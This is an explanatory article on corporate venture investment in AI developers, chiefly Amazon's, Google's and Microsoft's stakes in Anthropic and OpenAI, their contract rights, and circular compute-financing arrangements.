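# Corporate venture investment in AI startups and its effects on safety and governance

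## What corporate venture investment in AI is, and who does it

Corporate venture capital (CVC) is investment by an established company, directly or through its own fund, in startups it does not control. Intel, Cisco and Microsoft were the biggest corporate venture investors between 1969 and 1999. CVC in artificial intelligence now involves some of the largest sums in private finance. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the chip designer Nvidia has invested in both. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are model developers, companies that train their own general-purpose AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the chief cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power, and this largely explains their interest in AI startups.

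An independent venture capital firm also buys minority stakes in startups, but it does so with other people's money. It raises a fund from pension schemes, endowments and the like, sells the shares some years later and pays its backers. Financial return is the whole job. A company that invests its own money usually wants something else as well, such as technology, customers or sales of its own products, and people in the trade call it a strategic investor. (Not always: Dell's venture arm bought into internet startups mainly for the returns.)

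A full acquisition gives the buyer control, so it can replace the managers and fold the startup into its own business. Authorities normally have to review a big acquisition under merger control law. An ordinary supply contract gives the supplier no ownership. A startup that rents servers from Amazon owes Amazon the bill, and Amazon gains nothing extra if the startup becomes valuable. AI deals are confusing because the same two companies often sign a share purchase and a long computing contract at about the same time.

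### The forms it takes

Many companies run a fund, with its own staff and budget, that buys fairly small stakes in many startups. Samsung Ventures and Micron Ventures, the investment arms of two memory-chip makers, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in the second quarter of 2026, according to the consultancy Aranca's *Corporate Venture Capital Deal Analysis* (2026). Top management decides on the largest investments, which come straight from the parent company's balance sheet. Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI this way in July 2019. An investor and a startup can also form a joint venture, a new company that they own together. In February 2025, the Japanese technology group SoftBank and OpenAI announced SB OpenAI Japan, an equally owned joint venture to sell OpenAI's technology to large Japanese firms.

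This section includes joint ventures, although they are not strictly stakes in the startup, because they tie the two companies' commercial fortunes together in much the same way and because the partner is often a shareholder too, as SoftBank is in OpenAI. A co-creation partnership is a looser arrangement in which a large company and a startup agree to develop a product together, usually with the large company's data, network or customers. It requires no new company and sometimes no shares, and telecom operators often use it.

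Corporate venture funds also aren't always clearly separate from their parents' balance sheets. GamesBeat's *U.S. Q4 VC investment results should renew optimism for 2026* quotes market analysts who found that many venture arms drew on their parents' capital to join large AI rounds in 2025. In such deals, the parent is mostly investing its own money under the fund's name.

Cloud companies' multibillion-dollar stakes in AI developers stretch the classic definition further. Textbooks describe a large firm taking a modest position in a small, specialist one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is small. Anthropic's round in the second quarter of 2026 valued it at $965 billion, OpenAI's last known valuation at the end of June was $852 billion, and both had by then filed confidentially to list their shares. But these stakes still have the features that matter for governance, because the investor holds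 a minority, does not formally control the company, and wants more than a return. The standard US statistics also count venture arms and direct corporate stakes together as CVC. They appear in the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by a private-market data company and the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body. A narrower definition that excluded Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would also miss most of what people worry about.

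### What each side gets

A model developer needs computing power above all. Training a large model occupies tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the developer keeps spending afterward because every answer a customer receives also uses computing power. Ordinary venture funds are not set up to cover spending on this scale. According to NVCA (2026), 585 traditional US venture funds raised a total of $67 billion in 2025. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round a few months later.

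That does not quite explain why the money should come from Amazon or Nvidia, since startups can also get very large checks from hedge funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds. PitchBook and NVCA found that in the first half of 2026, such investors took part in US rounds worth $325.1 billion, while rounds with a corporate investor were worth $330.1 billion. The whole market was $412.7 billion, so the two totals must mostly describe the same rounds.

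Chips and data centers are harder to get than cash. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and the cloud providers own the buildings and power connections and employ the staff to run them. A developer could rent all of this with a sovereign fund's cash, but when capacity is short, the supplier chooses whom to serve, and a supplier that owns part of a customer has a reason to serve it early. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this matters in any particular contract.

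A cloud provider that invests in an AI developer can also offer distribution, which a hedge fund cannot. Large companies already buy much of their software through an account with a cloud provider, under terms their lawyers have approved. A developer whose models appear in the provider's catalog reaches those buyers without building a sales force. For a young company selling to banks and hospitals, this may be worth as much as a discount on servers.

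The investor often wants the technology itself. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its office software and search engine, which it could not have done as quickly with its own models. The investor may also want the startup as a customer. Henry Chesbrough, a management scholar at Berkeley, called an investment "enabling" if it stimulates demand for the investor's other products. He had in mind complementary goods in the wider market, and he warned that such an investment pays off only if the investor captures a good part of the growth it creates. A cloud provider can remove much of that doubt by investing in a developer that has signed a compute commitment, a contract to buy a minimum amount of computing. Some of the provider's money then comes back as sales.

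Investors also gain information, a less visible reward. An investor that sees a developer's plans learns which methods are working, how much computing the next generation of models will need, and which chips suit them. This is valuable to companies that must plan years ahead, such as those deciding where to build data centers or designing chips.

Companies also invest in AI startups as insurance. Google's Gemini models compete directly with Anthropic's Claude, but Google also owns part of Anthropic. If Claude takes customers from Gemini, Google recovers some of the loss through its shares. A company's stake in its competitor is called a cross-holding, a term that also covers one investor's stakes in several competitors. Google's stake in Anthropic is prudent, but competition authorities have reason to ask whether it weakens Google's incentive to beat Anthropic.

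### How much of the money is corporate

Corporate investors take part in a minority of venture deals, but in nearly all of the largest. According to PitchBook and NVCA, 21.1% of US venture deals across all sectors included a corporate investor in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in a decade. Those deals accounted for 82.6% of the money invested, up from 65.1% in 2025.

| Period | US rounds with a corporate investor | Total value of those rounds | Average round |
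|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,295 | $176.0 billion | $41 million |
| 2023 | 2,865 | $83.0 billion | $29 million |
| 2025 | 2,606 | $189.7 billion | $73 million |
| First half of 2026 | 1,072 | $330.1 billion | $308 million |

PitchBook and NVCA base both percentages only on deals whose investors they know. The 1,072 deals behind the 21.1% figure are a share of roughly 5,100 such deals, out of 9,646 counted in the half-year. The excluded deals are probably small, so leaving them out hardly affects the share by value. PitchBook and NVCA also revise their figures, and their 2025 total for rounds with a corporate investor is now $189.7 billion, down from $196.7 billion in the edition GamesBeat quoted.

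A bigger problem is that these figures count the whole round. If a corporate fund puts $50 million into a $65 billion round, all $65 billion is counted as corporate. NVCA's 2025 data give a rough idea of the overstatement. "Nontraditional" investors, a group that includes hedge funds, sovereign funds and endowments as well as corporations, joined rounds worth about $266 billion, or 83% of the $320 billion total. NVCA conservatively estimated that these investors contributed $80 billion to $100 billion or more themselves, roughly a third of the $266 billion, and corporations supplied only part of that. The 82.6% figure is therefore far too high as an estimate of the corporate share of the cash, though it is a fair measure of how rarely a giant round happens without a corporation.

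These figures don't separate AI from other sectors, but the same report's totals imply that between 77% and 93% of US AI venture funding in the first half of 2026 was raised in rounds with a corporate investor, counting the full value of each round. AI companies raised $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion US total, leaving $56.8 billion for all other companies. The low end assumes that all of this remainder was raised in rounds with a corporate investor, in which case AI companies raised $273.3 billion in such rounds. The high end assumes that none of it was.

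The consultancy Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) gives the only direct figure for AI. Deals that included corporate investors made up 68% of AI deal value in 2025, which Bain attributes largely to Big Tech. Bain does not explain how it counted. It puts AI at just over a quarter of global venture funding that year, while *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, gives a share more than twice as large. The two must define AI very differently, so Bain's 68% is best read as describing a narrower set of companies, and it does not fit well with the US figures above.

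The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported that funding rounds with corporate participation totaled $149.1 billion worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, or 66% of the $227.4 billion raised in all rounds. Aranca reported $115.7 billion for the same quarter, and neither publishes enough to explain the gap of more than $30 billion. Both totals depend heavily on Anthropic's $65 billion round. Without it, the corporate share in KPMG's figures drops to about 52%. PitchBook and NVCA note that investors had committed $15 billion of that round earlier, so only $50 billion was new.

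Statistics about corporate investment in AI startups heavily reflect two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. CB Insights data reported in the newspaper Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) put global venture investment at $698.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In that data, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together about a third of the total. A sector-wide percentage can jump in a quarter because one of them closed a funding round.

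Corporate interest in AI startups predates the current boom and extends beyond its largest deals. Before the present wave of giant funding rounds, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of US startups and found that 71% of the top AI startups had at least one corporate investor. Corporations made up only 16% of those startups' investors, so a startup typically had one or two companies among many backers. This is probably still true of most AI startups.

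Measured by number of deals, the typical corporate investor is very different from Amazon. The busiest one Aranca found in the second quarter of 2026 was Innovationsstarter, part of Hamburg's public development bank, with 22 deals. Many ordinary corporations have been pulling back, which PitchBook and NVCA attribute to companies keeping cash to cover their own rising AI costs. The investors left at the top are a small number of cloud providers and chip makers, SoftBank, and a few others.

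### What the stakes might change

If a handful of cloud providers and chip makers finance the leading AI developers, supply their computing and sell their models, control over the most capable systems may end up with companies that were already dominant. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have struggled to challenge Google without another company's data centers, so these investments may have increased competition among models while reducing it among cloud providers and chip makers.

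Corporate investment could also skew what startups research. A developer that depends on one investor for chips and customers has reasons to work on what runs well on those chips and what those customers will buy, even if the investor never tells it to. But a large, patient investor can also fund work that no customer has asked for yet, which a startup living from one funding round to the next usually cannot afford.

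Of the effects of corporate investment, the effect on safety practice matters most to people outside the industry and is the hardest to observe. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Following a framework can delay a product, which costs money for an investor that planned to sell the model or the computing power behind it. But an investor that could lose its reputation or large corporate clients may also want the tests done properly. An investor's influence on safety practice depends largely on whether it can press its view through votes, a board seat, or the power to withhold the next payment or shipment of chips.

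## What rights the investor receives

A company that invests in a model developer usually signs several contracts with it at about the same time. One sets the price at which a loan converts into shares. Others set out who may see the developer's accounts, who may sell its models, and who may study or reuse its research. The parties treat most of this as confidential, but a good deal became public through a 2024 study in which the US government compelled five companies to hand over documents, and through the prospectus Anthropic had to publish to list its shares in November 2026.

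### The FTC's study

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions even if it suspects no wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. The orders covered the three largest partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, according to press reports: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Staff in the agency's Office of Technology reported the findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

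Staff asked for the agreements, the companies' internal reasons for signing them, and whatever the companies had told other governments. They also asked how the deals worked in practice, for instance in decisions about product releases, and how they affected competition and the supply of inputs AI developers need. The companies supplied documents until September 2024, so the study describes the contracts as they stood then. According to press reports that staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

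Staff had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out passages and often wrote "at least one partnership" instead of naming the companies. But only one of the three partnerships involves OpenAI, so any term that staff found in "multiple" partnerships must appear in Anthropic's contract with Amazon, its contract with Google, or both. Staff also declined to judge whether any term broke the law.

### Convertible notes

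A convertible note is a loan that can be turned into shares at a price or on terms fixed in advance. Amazon and Google built their stakes in Anthropic this way. Infobae reports that their notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 18, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026).

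The gap between those prices explains most of the change in the value of Amazon's and Google's investments. A $1 billion note that converts at $2.09 gives about 478 million shares. At $70, the bottom of the price range that Anthropic first offered investors, those shares would have been worth $33.5 billion. At the final price of $83, they were worth $39.7 billion. At the higher conversion price, $1 billion converts into 198 million shares, worth $16.4 billion at $83.

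Until its note converts into shares, the investor is a lender. It ranks ahead of shareholders if the company fails, and it can become a shareholder if the company does well. Its priority over shareholders is probably worth less than it sounds, because a model developer that rents most of its computers has little for creditors to seize, and its most valuable employees can leave. Most of the note's value comes from the right to convert. An investor whose note is worth forty times its face value as shares will not ask for the cash back, so a lender's usual threat to demand repayment never had much force here.

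Anthropic had to record its notes as a debt at their current value, so every rise in the value of its shares counted as a loss. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.29 billion, according to NDTV Profit. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that about $72 billion of that loss came from changes in the value of the notes and similar instruments. Investors recorded corresponding gains, with Amazon reporting $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune (2026). Almost none of these gains and losses were cash. thezvi advises treating the notes as already converted, counting the extra shares, and ignoring the loss on the notes, which seems right for anyone trying to judge the business.

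Notes also made the size of the stakes hard to see. Amazon did not publish a percentage, and in June 2026 Fortune estimated it from Amazon's filings at somewhere in the mid-to-high teens. Google's holding became known through court documents, which put it at 14% in March 2025. Siegler's *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake* recounts that Anthropic's lawyers decided to send The New York Times an unredacted version.

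### Non-voting shares

A non-voting share gives its holder a claim on the company's value but no vote in general shareholder decisions. Before Anthropic's listing, Amazon and Google each agreed to convert some of their notes into the company's non-voting shares, called Class N. An amended prospectus of November 17 put Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7% of all Anthropic's shares and Google's at 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable. If Amazon converted every note it holds, it would have about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8%.

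The first two percentages are slightly out of date. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares when it filed that amendment, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that it and some existing holders sold 980 million. If Amazon's 1.92 billion shares were 14.7% of the total, there were about 13.1 billion shares. If Anthropic issued nearly all of the additional 155 million, Amazon's stake would fall to about 14.5%. Financial Express valued Amazon's holding at about $159 billion and Google's at about $149 billion at the offer price.

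Neither company can vote on ordinary business with its Class N shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and that a separate trust elects most of the directors. Public shareholders have the other 49.9% of the general vote.

Amazon can't vote its Class N shares, but according to Infobae, a Class N share becomes an ordinary voting share once its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that Amazon's agreement with the banks that ran the listing barred it from selling any shares for the first 27 days, and that the last restrictions run for up to 365 days. For most of 2027, Amazon therefore can't sell its whole stake in protest, as an unhappy shareholder usually would.

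Class N shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes from the final prospectus. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, gives each class of shares its own vote on certain changes to the company's charter, chiefly those that would damage that class's rights. Amazon holds 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%, so together they could block such a change. This protects their property but would give them no say over what Anthropic builds or when it releases a model.

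### Ownership caps

Both investors have also accepted a limit on how much of Anthropic they may own, which Infobae reports as 14.99% for Google and 12% for Amazon. Google's 13.7% stake is under its limit, but Amazon's 14.7% stake appears to exceed its limit. The amended prospectus adds only that Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap. Infobae and Asianet Newsable both report Amazon's cap and stake, but neither explains the discrepancy.

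Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are about 14.7% of the 13.1 billion that exist after the listing, so the contract can't be using that total to measure Amazon's holding against the 12% cap. A "fully diluted" total also includes the shares that employне options, unconverted notes and the like could become. On that basis, Financial Express puts Amazon close to 11%, below the cap. The 12% cap and the 14.7% stake may therefore be based on different share totals.

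A second explanation is that the 12% cap limits only Amazon's conversion of notes, so shares it acquired in other ways might not count. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* cites Bloomberg as saying that the cap governs note conversions and that Amazon has promised to keep to it. The two explanations could both be true. The published accounts of the prospectus do not give the contract's definition, so how the 12% fits the 14.7% remains unestablished.

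If Amazon can choose whether to waive the cap, the cap at least partly protects Amazon, which may want to show a regulator or a rival cloud customer that its stake is limited. Amazon gives up little financially under the cap, because its unconverted notes represent roughly 1.56 billion shares, worth about $130 billion at the offer price, and rise and fall with Anthropic's share price just as shares would. By early December, with the shares at $110.76, Protos valued Amazon's whole position, including the notes, at $386 billion.

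### The right to buy more, and to hold money back

Large investors often negotiate a right to buy shares later. An agreement with Anthropic in March 2026 gave Google the option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N shares at the listing, at the same price as the public, according to NDTV Profit. Google used the option and was one of seven companies that together bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought the remaining $6 billion. The purchases would have lapsed if the listing had failed, according to Clubic.

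Clubic calculated that Google's $10 billion would buy 135.1 million shares at $74 each, the middle of the original price range. At $83, it would buy about 120.5 million.

These buyers paid the full offer price but were guaranteed shares. Other investors had asked for several times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, so most of them presumably got fewer than they wanted. Shares bought for $10 billion at the offer price were worth about $13.3 billion by early December. All seven companies make chips or memory or rent out computing, so each has some reason besides profit to own Anthropic shares.

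Amazon's option is larger. In April 2026 it invested $5 billion and said it might add up to $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion, below the $380 billion at which other investors had bought in February and the more than $800 billion they were offering by April. NDTV Profit describes the further $20 billion as an option, while Infobae describes it as a commitment. Both say Amazon had invested $13 billion by April, but Protos says $18 billion, which may include a later installment.

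Funding in stages gives an investor some power that its shares do not. NDTV Profit reports a further $15 billion of financing from Amazon, in installments of $5 billion tied to milestones in computing capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A developer that needs the next installment to pay its bills will work hard to meet the target, and revenue targets in particular reward selling more, sooner.

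How much this clause matters depends on how badly the developer needs the money. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as thezvi notes, and its listing raised about $79 billion more. A delayed $5 billion would hardly hurt it now, but the same clause would have been alarming in 2023.

### Board seats, observers and advice

A director votes on the developer's biggest decisions and owes the developer legal duties. A board observer may attend board meetings and see board papers but may not vote. Observers can speak if the board lets them, and they hear about problems early.

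Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat while under scrutiny from competition authorities. FTC staff found that this did not end the flow of information to Microsoft. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which would hold regular meetings for its stakeholders. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in 2023.

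Amazon has neither a director nor an observer on Anthropic's board, according to NDTV Profit's account of the October prospectus. Many venture capital firms get a board seat or observer rights for far smaller investments.

Investors can receive less formal rights instead. The FTC's staff found that in at least one partnership, the cloud provider's senior executives could consult with or advise the developer. At least one partnership gave the investor advance notice of important decisions, and at least one gave it input on a subject that staff redacted. Advance notice is weaker than a veto, but it lets an investor object in private, offer money to change the decision, or prepare for it. Staff reported that investors had used these rights to differing degrees, but published no example of an investor changing a decision through them.

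### Information

The FTC's staff found that the investors had access to extensive information about the developers' businesses. At least one cloud provider had access to its partner's customer counts and looked at weekly revenue trends. In at least one case, the contract required the developer to share financial and performance figures, which one respondent called "very sensitive". An ordinary cloud supplier could infer some of this from its own billing, but not the developer's direct sales.

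Some of the information was technical. At least one partnership let one company's employees work inside the other, and one respondent described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one investor could see the output of its partner's models and planned to use that output to train its own models. Another valued the relationship as a "multi-year crystal ball" showing what AI infrastructure would need.

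In several of these partnerships, the investor and the developer worked together on chips. Anthropic has said publicly that it works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, on future generations of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon benefits because a demanding customer finds faults that a laboratory would miss. At least one cloud provider also saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training solely on a competitor's chips. The developers received engineers to fix failures, and at least one discussed using its investor's own data for training.

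The financial part of this advantage has shrunk in Anthropic's case since the study. A listed company must publish its results every quarter, so Amazon now sees many of the same figures as everyone else, perhaps a few weeks earlier. A listing does not expose training methods, which a company has good reason to keep secret. If the engineers' exchanges continue, Amazon or Google would still learn things through them that other shareholders do not.

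### Exclusivity and parity

OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. An exclusivity clause like this prevents the developer from choosing among cloud providers. When Microsoft could not supply enough chips, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to rent them elsewhere.

A parity clause is milder than exclusivity because it lets the developer sell through other channels, so long as the investor's customers get an equally good deal. One cloud provider told the FTC that its "core ask" was to have new models and updates available at the same time as on another channel, and that it also wanted equal features, pricing, sales commissions and marketing. In at least one partnership, the developer could not launch a model on its own service before launching it on its investor's cloud, or keep substantially better models for its direct customers.

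A parity clause constrains the developer's business more than a 14% non-voting stake does, because a product launch has to wait until both companies are ready. But the clause cannot make the developer release a model, because the developer owes the investor nothing under it if it holds the model back from its own customers.

Staff found restrictions on sharing benefits with other cloud companies in multiple partnerships, so at least one of Anthropic's contracts had them in 2024. Despite these restrictions, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude. Clubic reports that Anthropic describes each of the three as an investor, customer, distributor and competitor.

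### Licenses to models

A license lets the investor use the developer's technology without owning it. It might cover only the right to run a finished model and sell access to it, or it might also include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), the source code, or the training methods. The more the license covers, the more work the investor could continue without the developer.

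The FTC's staff found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud provider access to some of the developer's core technology, in some cases with a right to test or commercialize it. Two of the three partnerships studied were Anthropic's, so at least one of these was too, though staff did not publish how much of Claude's technology the license covered. One cloud provider called its partnership a "bridge" to use until its own models were good enough. Executives at another agreed that it made little sense to also pay to build their own models.

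The clearest public example is Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation," and that Microsoft also had the people, the computing and the data. Shares in a company that collapses are worth nothing, but a license that broad might be worth more after the collapse, because the investor could hire the company's staff.

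The parties can limit a license by setting an expiry date, leaving out certain uses, or excluding systems above some level of capability. These limits work well for weights and code, which the investor can delete, but badly for what its engineers learned while the license was in force.

### Revenue shares

Under a revenue share, one company pays the other a percentage of its sales. FTC staff confirmed that companies in multiple partnerships shared revenue, and cited press reports that the investors' share included sales through the developer's own service. An investor with a revenue share is paid from the first sale even if the developer is losing money, while a shareholder in a loss-making company can wait years for a dividend.

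Anthropic's visible arrangement with Amazon, Google and Microsoft is a sales commission. When a customer uses Claude through an account with one of these companies, that company collects the payment, keeps a cut and passes on the rest. Such sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Clubic, and 48% in the first half, according to NDTV Profit. The commission gives the cloud providers no control over Anthropic, but all three know that losing any one of them as a sales channel would hurt the company.

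A revenue share also makes delays more expensive for the investor. If a good model comes out three months late, an investor that receives a percentage of sales until a fixed date loses three months of income for good, while one that holds only shares loses little as long as the company is worth as much in the end.

### What OpenAI's investors hold

OpenAI's terms are harder to check than Anthropic's because OpenAI has not yet had to publish a prospectus. It has filed to list its shares and may do so in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. Since the FTC's study, most of what outsiders know about its contracts has come from summaries that the companies chose to publish.

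Microsoft's rights have changed most. At the time of the study, it had a claim on OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion, and staff knew of no public disclosure about the nature of its ownership. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft swapped its capped claim for ordinary equity, which has no limit on gains. The two companies then valued its stake of about 27% at roughly $135 billion.

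The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI also changed Microsoft's license. The license had not covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board was responsible for deciding when the company had reached AGI, so in principle it could have ended Microsoft's access by a vote. The new terms extended Microsoft's license for models and products to 2032, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI, and required an independent panel to check any claim that it had. In return, OpenAI could rent computing from other providers without first offering Microsoft the business.

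In April 2026 the companies loosened the arrangement again. Microsoft's license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider, although they still normally appear first on Microsoft's. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's sales. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap, and no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI.

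Microsoft's percentage stake in OpenAI has probably fallen since October 2025. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to heise online's *Anthropic becomes the world's most valuable AI startup*. The new shares would make up about 14.3% of the company and reduce existing stakes in proportion. A 27% stake would fall to about 23% if its holder bought no new shares and OpenAI received all the money.

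Three other strategic investors supplied most of that round. Amazon promised $50 billion, paying $15 billion at first and making the other $35 billion conditional. Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. At the round's valuation, Amazon's full $50 billion would buy about 5.9% of OpenAI and Nvidia's investment about 3.5%. SoftBank, which had already invested heavily, expected to end up with about 13%.

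| Investor | Developer | Stake | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7%, or 23.8% with all notes converted | Prospectus as amended, November 17, 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% | Prospectus as amended, November 17, 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% | Companies' announcement, October 2025, before the 2026 round |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13% | SoftBank's own figure, February 2026, counting money promised |
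| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to about 5.9% | $50 billion at the March 2026 valuation |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 3.5% | $30 billion at the March 2026 valuation |

Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft now own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the rights that come with it, as Amazon's investments show. Amazon's deal with OpenAI gave it a holding of under 6% and made it the only outside cloud provider allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build and manage AI agents. Amazon has a much larger stake in Anthropic, but Google and Microsoft also sell Claude.

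## Investment that returns as payments for computing

By October 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Critics call such deals circular financing because the investor's money comes back to it as purchases by the startup. They suspect that the investor's reported sales and profits depend on its own money. Checking this requires tracing cash separately from changes in the value of shares.

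### How the money moves

A cloud provider buys a stake in a developer. At about the same time, the developer commits to buying computing from the provider, often agreeing to pay whether or not it uses it. As the developer uses the servers, the provider bills it and records the payments as revenue. If the developer does well, other investors buy new shares at a higher price. The provider then revalues its own stake and counts the increase as profit, even though it hasn't sold any shares.

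In an example with invented figures, a provider pays $10 billion for 10% of a developer, which values the developer at $100 billion. Over the next year, the developer buys $4 billion of computing from the provider, which spends $2.5 billion supplying it. Outside investors then buy a few new shares at a price that values the developer at $300 billion, so the provider's stake is worth about $30 billion.

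| Event | Provider's cash | Provider's reported profit |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 10% of the developer | −$10 billion | None |
| Sells it computing | +$1.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Revalues its stake | None | +$20 billion |
| Total | −$8.5 billion | +$21.5 billion |

The provider supplied the computing, so the $1.5 billion is ordinary profit. The $20 billion comes from revaluing the shares the provider holds, and it becomes cash only if the provider sells them.

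Whether the $4 billion computing bill was circular depends on the developer's other income. A developer with no customers paid it out of the provider's investment, but one that received $6 billion from customers that year could pay it from that revenue and keep the whole $10 billion investment in the bank. The provider's accounts look the same in both cases, so only the developer's cash flow can distinguish them.

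*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $12.3 billion of Amazon's $16.8 billion pre-tax gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 to a revaluation after Anthropic's February funding round. Two financial investors, Singapore's GIC and the hedge fund Coatue, led that round, but its $30 billion included part of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised the previous November, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. So Microsoft and Nvidia, both suppliers to Anthropic, helped pay the price at which Amazon, another supplier, marked up its stake. Since November 19, 2026, trading on the Nasdaq has set Anthropic's share price, and suppliers have much less influence over it.

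The matching losses on Anthropic's notes and similar instruments were $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. They made up roughly $94.3 billion of a $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

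### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on November 10, 2026, lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the year ending September 30, 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

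Older totals still circulate. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* drew on a confidential draft and covered six partners. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion in October, but according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, this figure mixes firm commitments with potential spending. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that Anthropic left its own table of obligations blank until November 2, when it filled in a total of $895.4 billion.

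Some of the growth came from larger deals rather than better counting. Between the September draft and the November 2 version, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and the maximum under its deal with SpaceX's AI unit rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. Anthropic's total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that it expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount.

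The table below lists the largest contracts named in press accounts of the prospectus. Most of the amounts come from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Some of the details on Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out AI chips, come from a November 19 note by the analyst Nick Patience.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | When Anthropic can leave |
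|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | After a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from March |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion from November 2026 | As with Google and Amazon, plus some capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
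| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion by 2033 | Deal depends on financing not yet found |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion by 2034 | May end a $34.9 billion contract because Lambda missed a deadline |

### Paying for capacity whether or not it is used

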